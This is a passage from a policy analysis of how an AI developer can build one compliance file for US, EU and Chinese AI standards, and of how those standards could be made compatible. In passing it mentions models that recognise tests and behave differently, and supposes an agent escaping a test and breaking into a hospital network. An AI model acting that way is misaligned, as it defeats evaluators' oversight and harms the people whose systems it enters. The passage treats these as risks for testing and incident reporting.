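The developer should record each test in more detail than any one authority wants, because it can cut details from a report later but can't recover a setting it didn't record. For the hacking test, it should record the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and every result, for both first attempts and the best of ten. It can also use this record for a report under the G7's code for AI developers.

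The table below applies the method to the developer's model and chat service, including the refund agent. The requirements are selected examples, so the table does not measure how much the three sets of standards overlap. "Enough" means the same evidence, translated where necessary, fits the main documents in all three markets.

| Requirement | Shared evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make someone responsible for AI risks | List of roles and powers | Enough |
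| Test for hacking ability | Full test report | Enough |
| Test for help with biological weapons | Full test report | Enough |
| Test for loss of control | Full test report | Enough |
| Protect the model's parameters from theft | Access records and security tests | Enough |
| Monitor the service after release | Monitoring plan and results | Enough |
| Explain a refusal to a customer | The reason, the facts used and the log | Enough |
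| Record the training data | Register of sources | Public summaries for the EU and California; permissions and a sampled review for China |
| Describe the model | Technical description | The EU's form; Chinese documents about the service |
| Test for harmful content | General content tests | China's own questions and pass marks |
| Keep people in control of the agent | Approval limits and a stop control | A plan for recovering wrongly sent money, for China |
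| Report incidents | One incident log | Each authority's deadline and form |
| Mark images | Signed metadata and a watermark | China's metadata field and label wording |
| Respect copyright | Data register and complaints procedure | A policy for following EU copyright law |
| Inform US federal buyers | Model summary and acceptable use policy | A way for users to report bad outputs |
| Decide how long to keep output logs | None | Conflict: some Chinese logs must last six months; the EU marking code wants logs deleted once they have served their purpose |
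| Answer disputed political questions | None | Conflict: core socialist values in China; ideological neutrality for US federal buyers |

For 7 of the 17 requirements, one piece of evidence is enough in all three markets. Another 8 need additions, and 2 conflict. These counts depend on how finely the list is divided. If the three tests for dangerous capabilities counted as one requirement, the same evidence would be enough for only 5 of 15. In China, the only documents that call for those tests are ones that no authority enforces.

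The conflicts in the table also differ in how much they cost to resolve. Setting two deletion dates resolves the conflict over logs, but maintaining a separate version of the service for political answers could cost more than everything else in the table.

### Checking the file and keeping it current

An ISO auditor checks the management system, and the Code's outside evaluators check the model. Neither normally checks whether the developer's crosswalk is correct. Someone who did not write the crosswalk should read both clauses in each row and ask whether the company could have the evidence and still fail the requirement. The match that relies on the user manual fails this test, because the company could have a manual even if nobody could stop the refund agent.

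Schiff warns that auditors and certifiers in general struggle to assess whether organisations follow a standard, and recommends independent accreditation and public reporting. Until accreditation and reporting improve, the developer should give reviewers the raw test results as well as the summary.

A company should reopen the file as soon as there is a new model version, a new use, an incident or a change to one of the texts. The texts change often, as TC260's yearly updates and the EU's Digital Omnibus show, and so do the crosswalks. An industry committee revised the crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894 in August 2025, so NIST's original is out of date.

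A standard can also lose its legal effect without any change to its text. According to the draft of prEN 18286, the presumption of conformity lasts only as long as the Official Journal lists the standard. The developer should check that list before each release and record the date.

### One version, several versions or none

Reliable figures on compliance costs are scarce. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. These estimates predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they are little help in estimating the cost of testing a frontier model.

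Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A company that spends €300,000 on a quality system for 20 products pays €15,000 per product, while a start-up with one product pays the full €300,000 for it. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that fragmented rules favour large companies. It also cites an estimate by APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year. That range is too wide to use for budgeting, and it doesn't measure how much a company would save with a better compliance file.

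A company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. Microsoft did this with privacy in 2018, when it extended the main rights under the GDPR to its consumer customers worldwide. OpenAI's single safety framework for California and the EU is a smaller example. This saves engineers from maintaining several versions, but it can't resolve conflicts between rules, and it may burden customers with restrictions that their own government doesn't require.

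Regional versions, like Apple's in China, resolve conflicts but duplicate the testing. Changing models also takes time. DoorDash, an American delivery company, told congressional investigators that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A developer that plans to offer different models in different regions should therefore keep the model separate from the rest of the service from the start.

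Staying out of a market, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT in mainland China, appears to be the cheapest choice. A company can also withhold one feature instead of a whole product. In 2024 Meta kept its image-handling Llama models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but still offered text-only models there. A company that withholds a product or feature loses the revenue from it and may still be subject to some rules, because the AI Act can apply to a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output.

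For most developers, it makes more sense to share a model and nearly all of the evidence between the American and European services, and to give the Chinese service its own content controls and, if necessary, its own model. A Chinese version is worth preparing only if the developer has a realistic chance of registering it. A small company with few foreign customers may reasonably stay out until it can afford the extra tests.

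### Why a complete file does not guarantee access

Data rules can keep a service out of a market even if it follows every AI standard. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company said that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek could not have resolved that objection with a safety report, however good.

Both China and the EU restrict transfers of personal data abroad, so the developer can't simply copy conversations from every market to its headquarters after an incident. It is safer to keep the original logs where the users are and put a summary without personal data in the shared file.

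A government can also use export controls to stop its own companies from delivering products abroad. China's draft controls could keep a Chinese developer from installing its model on a European customer's servers, even if its European paperwork was in order. The developer might then have to offer online access instead, which would change the evidence it needs on security and data transfers.

The clearest recent case is American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, the subject of a November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash,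 Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the parts of the report it reviewed don't accuse either company of breaking a law.

The committees object mainly to where the models come from. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the same fear about AI models. The committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

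The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They also find that the model's behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That concern is reasonable, since any model can have hidden flaws, but it leaves a Chinese developer with no obvious test to pass. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the committees themselves acknowledge that American developers offer no open-weight alternative as good for the price.

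The report is not a law, and American companies can still use these models. But a Chinese developer that wants federal contractors as customers should find out whether those contractors are allowed to buy from it before paying for another round of tests.

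## Ways to make the three sets of standards compatible

Governments and standards bodies can reduce a developer's work by agreeing on vocabulary, on test methods, on a report format, on accepting each other's results, or on the requirements themselves. Each is harder than the one before. Work on vocabulary is well advanced. American and European institutes have practised joint tests without China, and some companies already report in a common format. But none of the three governments accepts another's tests of frontier models, and common requirements exist only as broad political promises.

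Faveri and colleagues study four earlier attempts to make standards compatible, in nanomaterials, EU spatial data, telecommunications and the web. Each resembles part of the problem with AI standards.

### Agreeing on words

The main forum is SC 42, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and the committee held its first plenary meeting in Beijing in 2018. More than 30 countries take part, each with one vote, so EU countries that vote together can outnumber the United States and China.

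NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the committee's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and from an OECD text. The European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard. China can turn an ISO text into a recommended national standard, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024. Adoption is not automatic, though. Europe wrote its own quality management standard when ISO's did not match the AI Act.

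Jens Eskelund, president of the EU Chamber of Commerce in China, writes in Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) that EU countries and China both help draft international AI standards, but that "activity is not the same as alignment". He warns that two parallel sets of standards could emerge. A shared vocabulary alone would not prevent this, because two governments can define "incident" identically and still require reports of very different ones.

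### Agreeing on how to test

Two laboratories can test the same model correctly and get very different results if they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose the model has a 15% chance of completing each simulated break-in on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 15%. One that allows ten will report about 80%, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.85^10, or roughly 20%. An official comparing the reports might think they described different models.

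A shared testing method would specify the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring, and let each government decide what score is too high. A network of national AI institutes has done the most practical work on this. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan and the European Commission, but not China.

In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined one of Meta's Llama models to compare their methods. In a later exercise, testers covered ten languages, including Mandarin, and found somewhat weaker safeguards outside English. In July 2025 the network tested agents and studied how settings such as the number of attempts affect results. These exercises can help testers improve their methods, but they can't show whether a Chinese laboratory would get the same score.

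Tests of AI models' hacking abilities are especially hard to share, because attackers could use them and developers could train their models on them. Each country could instead write its own secret tasks to a common specification. The countries' laboratories could then run their tasks on the same older open-weight model to see whose were harder.

Nanomaterials show why measurement should come early. In 2011 the European Commission recommended treating a material as a nanomaterial if at least half its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, so companies had to count particles to apply the definition. A thousand spheres 50 nanometres across weigh as much as one sphere of the same material 500 nanometres across. If a powder contains the two sizes in that ratio, the large particles make up half the weight, but 99.9% of the particles are small. A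 company using an instrument that responds mainly to weight could easily misclassify the powder.

The EU-funded NanoDefine project, which ran from 2013 to 2017, compared instruments and produced a procedure for choosing among them. A company could start with a cheap screening method and use electron microscopy in doubtful cases. The Commission kept the 50% threshold when it revised the definition in 2022.

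Faveri and colleagues count early definitions and measurement standards among their main lessons from nanotechnology. That lesson applies to AI, where lawmakers wrote duties about dangerous capabilities before laboratories had agreed how to measure them. The comparison is weaker for testing itself, because some models recognise a test and behave differently, whereas measuring a particle doesn't change its size. NanoDefine also had a single authority behind its definition, which AI testers in the three markets lack.

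### Agreeing on the form of a report

Governments can ask for test results in the same form even if they disagree about the test. The OECD launched the G7's AI reporting framework in February 2025 and published the first reports that April. Companies answer questions on seven subjects, including how they identify risks, protect their models and mark generated content. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first companies to take part, but no major Chinese developer was among them. Much of each report is free text, so comparing two companies takes a lot of reading.

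The OECD has also proposed a common format for AI incident reports, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. If authorities in California, Brussels and Beijing all accepted it, the developer would still have different deadlines, but it could prepare one description of the incident for all three.

*AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems carry a machine-readable label covering bias, energy use and the origin of data. Developers would report at least one overall measure of bias and one that compares groups. They would also report energy consumption on a specified task and hardware. Each government could then apply its own legal limits to the same figures.

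Wasi and colleagues expect government purchasing to spread the label faster than treaties could. They cite the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which became common after an American executive order and later purchasing rules required it. This is plausible because federal buyers already ask AI suppliers for basic documents. But a bias score, unlike a factual list of components, depends on the chosen measure and test data. The label also leaves out hacking, weapons and loss of control, where the three sets of standards overlap most.

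The EU's experience with spatial data suggests that even a modest common format takes years to adopt. Its 2007 INSPIRE directive required member states to share geographic data on 34 themes according to common specifications. This was meant to let an official planning for a flood on the Rhine, for example, combine maps from both sides of a border. The timetable ran to 2021, and many countries fell behind, partly because the specifications were complicated and agencies had to convert data they had collected for other purposes.

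The EU could take a slow member state to court, but nobody can make the United States and China adopt a common AI report. Such a report would have to be short, and companies would have to find it useful before any government required it.

### Accepting each other's tests

Mutual recognition is difficult even between allies. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 covering several kinds of product. It worked fairly well for telecommunications equipment, but the parts on electrical safety and medical devices never worked as planned. Regulators did not fully recognise each other's inspections of factories making human medicines until 2019. Neither the EU nor the United States has a comparable general agreement with China.

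Security tests of IT products are a closer parallel. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about 30 countries, including the United States and many EU members but not China, accept each other's security certificates, though generally only at the lower levels of scrutiny. Governments that will not accept a foreign test of a sensitive network device are unlikely to accept a foreign test of a frontier model's hacking ability.

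Governments also have very few certificates or approvals for frontier models that they could recognise. CAISI doesn't issue certificates, the EU's AI Office doesn't approve models before release, and Chinese registration mainly concerns content that other governments don't test for. A government would have to create a certificate before another could accept it.

Accreditation bodies check whether laboratories are competent, and bodies from all three markets already belong to an international arrangement for recognising each other's work. If the three markets agreed on a test, an accredited laboratory in Shanghai or Boston could run it. A developer can already try this on a small scale by using a qualified foreign laboratory as an outside evaluator under the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office would then have a foreign result to assess without having committed to accept others.

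### Agreeing on the requirements

World trade rules weakly encourage common requirements. A government must notify other WTO members of a draft product regulation that departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade, and it must consider their comments. The EU notified members of its draft AI Act in 2021. Notification gives foreign companies a chance to object early, but they can't block the regulation.

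WTO members also disagree about which standards count as international. The EU looks mainly to ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, while the United States also accepts bodies such as IEEE if their procedures are open enough. A dispute could be hard to resolve because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. The EU and China have joined a substitute arrangement for appeals, but the United States has not.

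Telecommunications are the classic example of common requirements succeeding. Before 1865, operators at some European borders had to copy out each telegram and hand it to the next country's service. That year, twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union and agreed on common rules, including the use of Morse code.

Governments can also support the wrong standard, as they did with computer networks. In the 1980s American and European governments favoured OSI, a set of protocols from official standards bodies. From 1990, US agencies were supposed to buy products that supported it. Users preferred the internet's TCP/IP, which already worked, and the US government dropped the requirement in 1995. The web, whose protocol HTTP runs on top of TCP/IP, spread after the research centre CERN made the web's software freely available in 1993.

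Companies have a reason to adopt common network standards without much pressure, because a computer that uses its own protocol can't communicate with the others. The same is true of standards for image metadata and of the protocols that let AI agents work together. But a developer can use its own hacking test without being cut off in this way, so a government or a large customer has to insist on common safety tests.

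Connecting systems also doesn't make governments trust each other. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, networks kept exchanging data, but more governments wanted their citizens' data stored at home. The objections in Congress to Chinese AI models are similar, because even a fully compatible model can come from a country the buyer's government distrusts.

### Who takes part in which forum

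| Forum | United States | European Union | China | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Member | Member states vote separately | Member | Voluntary standards |
| WTO | Member | Member | Member | Rules on trade barriers |
| G7 reporting framework | Takes part | Takes part | Outside the G7 | Company reports |
| Network of AI institutes | Founding member | Founding member | Not a founding member | Joint tests |
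| UN scientific panel | Opposed its appointment | Supports it | Supports it | Scientific reports |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | No member states | Founder and host | Training and cooperation, perhaps standards |
| US–China dialogue | Takes part | Not involved | Takes part | Talks and an incident channel |

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (SESEC) lists 37 members after later additions, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Chinese lawmakers ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), making China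 the first founding member to approve it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

It is unclear how much WAICO will do about standards. SESEC lists WAICO's priorities as building countries' AI capacity, matching supply with demand and supporting the UN. But RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's main functions. Fudan University reports that Xi Jinping mentioned cooperation on technological standards when he proposed the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders in 2025.

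SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or will in practice spread Chinese-led standards. Training could matter more than any vote in WAICO's council, because engineers who learn on Chinese models and tests may well keep using them at home. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

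The American government also plans to export standards to its allies. Its 2025 AI Action Plan includes them in a "full AI technology stack" with chips, models and software. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* compares this plan with the one China released the same month, and describes the American approach as built on private enterprise and democratic alliances and the Chinese one as state-led. Just Security examined the same two plans and found growing convergence in three policy areas.

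Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to shape multilateral forums instead of avoiding them. They argue that China gains diplomatically even if its engagement is "more performative than substantive". The United States can pursue the export plan and also take part in these forums, because selling its technology abroad does not prevent it from voting in Geneva.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing split between the United States and China in the summer of 2026. Stan's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that in June the G7 discussed access to American models for "trusted partners", while China's top diplomat called for a global cooperation organisation.

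More than 170 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Interoperability was among the Dialogue's themes, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). But neither the American nor the Chinese government had joined a new UN-linked commission on AI, Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* reports. American companies were heavily represented there, and Chinese companies and institutions were prominent in the standards programme nearby. Engineers from the two countries may therefore find it easier to cooperate than their governments do.

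The UN's scientific panel presented its preliminary report at the Dialogue. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, lead it (United Nations, 2026). The panel summarises evidence and does not write standards, but its reports could help standards bodies, for example by showing which tests predict harm outside the laboratory. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

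### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two countries established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also wanted to speed up work on military crisis communications.

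ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing the dialogue as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announcing it as an "AI Dialogue". The difference comes from Trump's preferred terminology, but it could confuse an official who has to decide whether an ordinary software failure is an "SI incident".

If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could use the channel to explain that the agent had malfunctioned and that the government had not ordered an attack. Chinese officials would need to know which model was involved, what it had done and whether the company had stopped it. The brief announcements do not define an incident or list the information each side must provide. An agreed form for such calls would be a small but valuable common standard.

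The channel also needs capable people on both sides. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". For example, the United States sent technical experts to an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

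At their Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without giving a specific definition. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips. The two governments can evidently talk about safety while restricting each other's technology, but the restrictions make it harder to share tests or let foreign inspectors examine a model.

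Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how this would work. One country could have a person approve every strike while the other only had people set a system's limits beforehand, and both could claim to have kept the promise. The promise doesn't affect civilian services, so the developer's compliance file stays the same.

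### How much should be the same

The usual argument for uniform standards is that they save money, especially for small companies. Faveri and colleagues, whose study Google's charitable arm funded, add that consistent rules discourage companies from choosing the country with the weakest rules. Separate systems also leave safety gaps. If a developer reports an escaped AI agent only to the EU, a company in Shanghai may later make the same mistake.

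Having different tests also has a safety benefit, because each can catch dangers the others miss. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If the tests are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single shared test. In practice the tests have some of the same weaknesses, so the benefit is smaller. It also depends on countries sharing their results, because a warning kept in one country's classified files can't help people elsewhere.

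Having several standards also allows experiments. In the 1990s most European mobile networks used one standard, GSM, while American companies used several. Europeans could soon take their phones across borders, a clear benefit of uniformity. But CDMA, a technique an American company developed for one of the competing systems, worked so well that Europe's next generation of networks used a version of it. If every country had been required to use GSM from the start, engineers would have had less opportunity to show that CDMA worked.

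Uniform standards can protect the companies that write them from competition. Wasi and colleagues warn that standards can become trade barriers if established companies control them or tie them to their own tools. They recommend open standards, cheap ways to comply and support for countries with less expertise. A test that only three laboratories in the world could afford to run would meet none of these recommendations, even if it were technically excellent.

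Different values are a reason to test political content differently, but not to test for hacking differently. The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), an analysis of 714 documents from the UN, WTO, OECD and NATO, favours cooperation in specific fields over comprehensive agreement on principles. Hacking tests and incident reports are good places to start because all three governments already want the information they provide.

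Governments would do best to share the procedure for a hacking test and keep their own thresholds and extra tests. The shared procedure should have an expiry date. ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publishing it, by which time developers will have released several generations of models. TC260's yearly updates are closer to the right pace. At each renewal, laboratories should have to show that the test still separates models that can break into real systems from those that can't.
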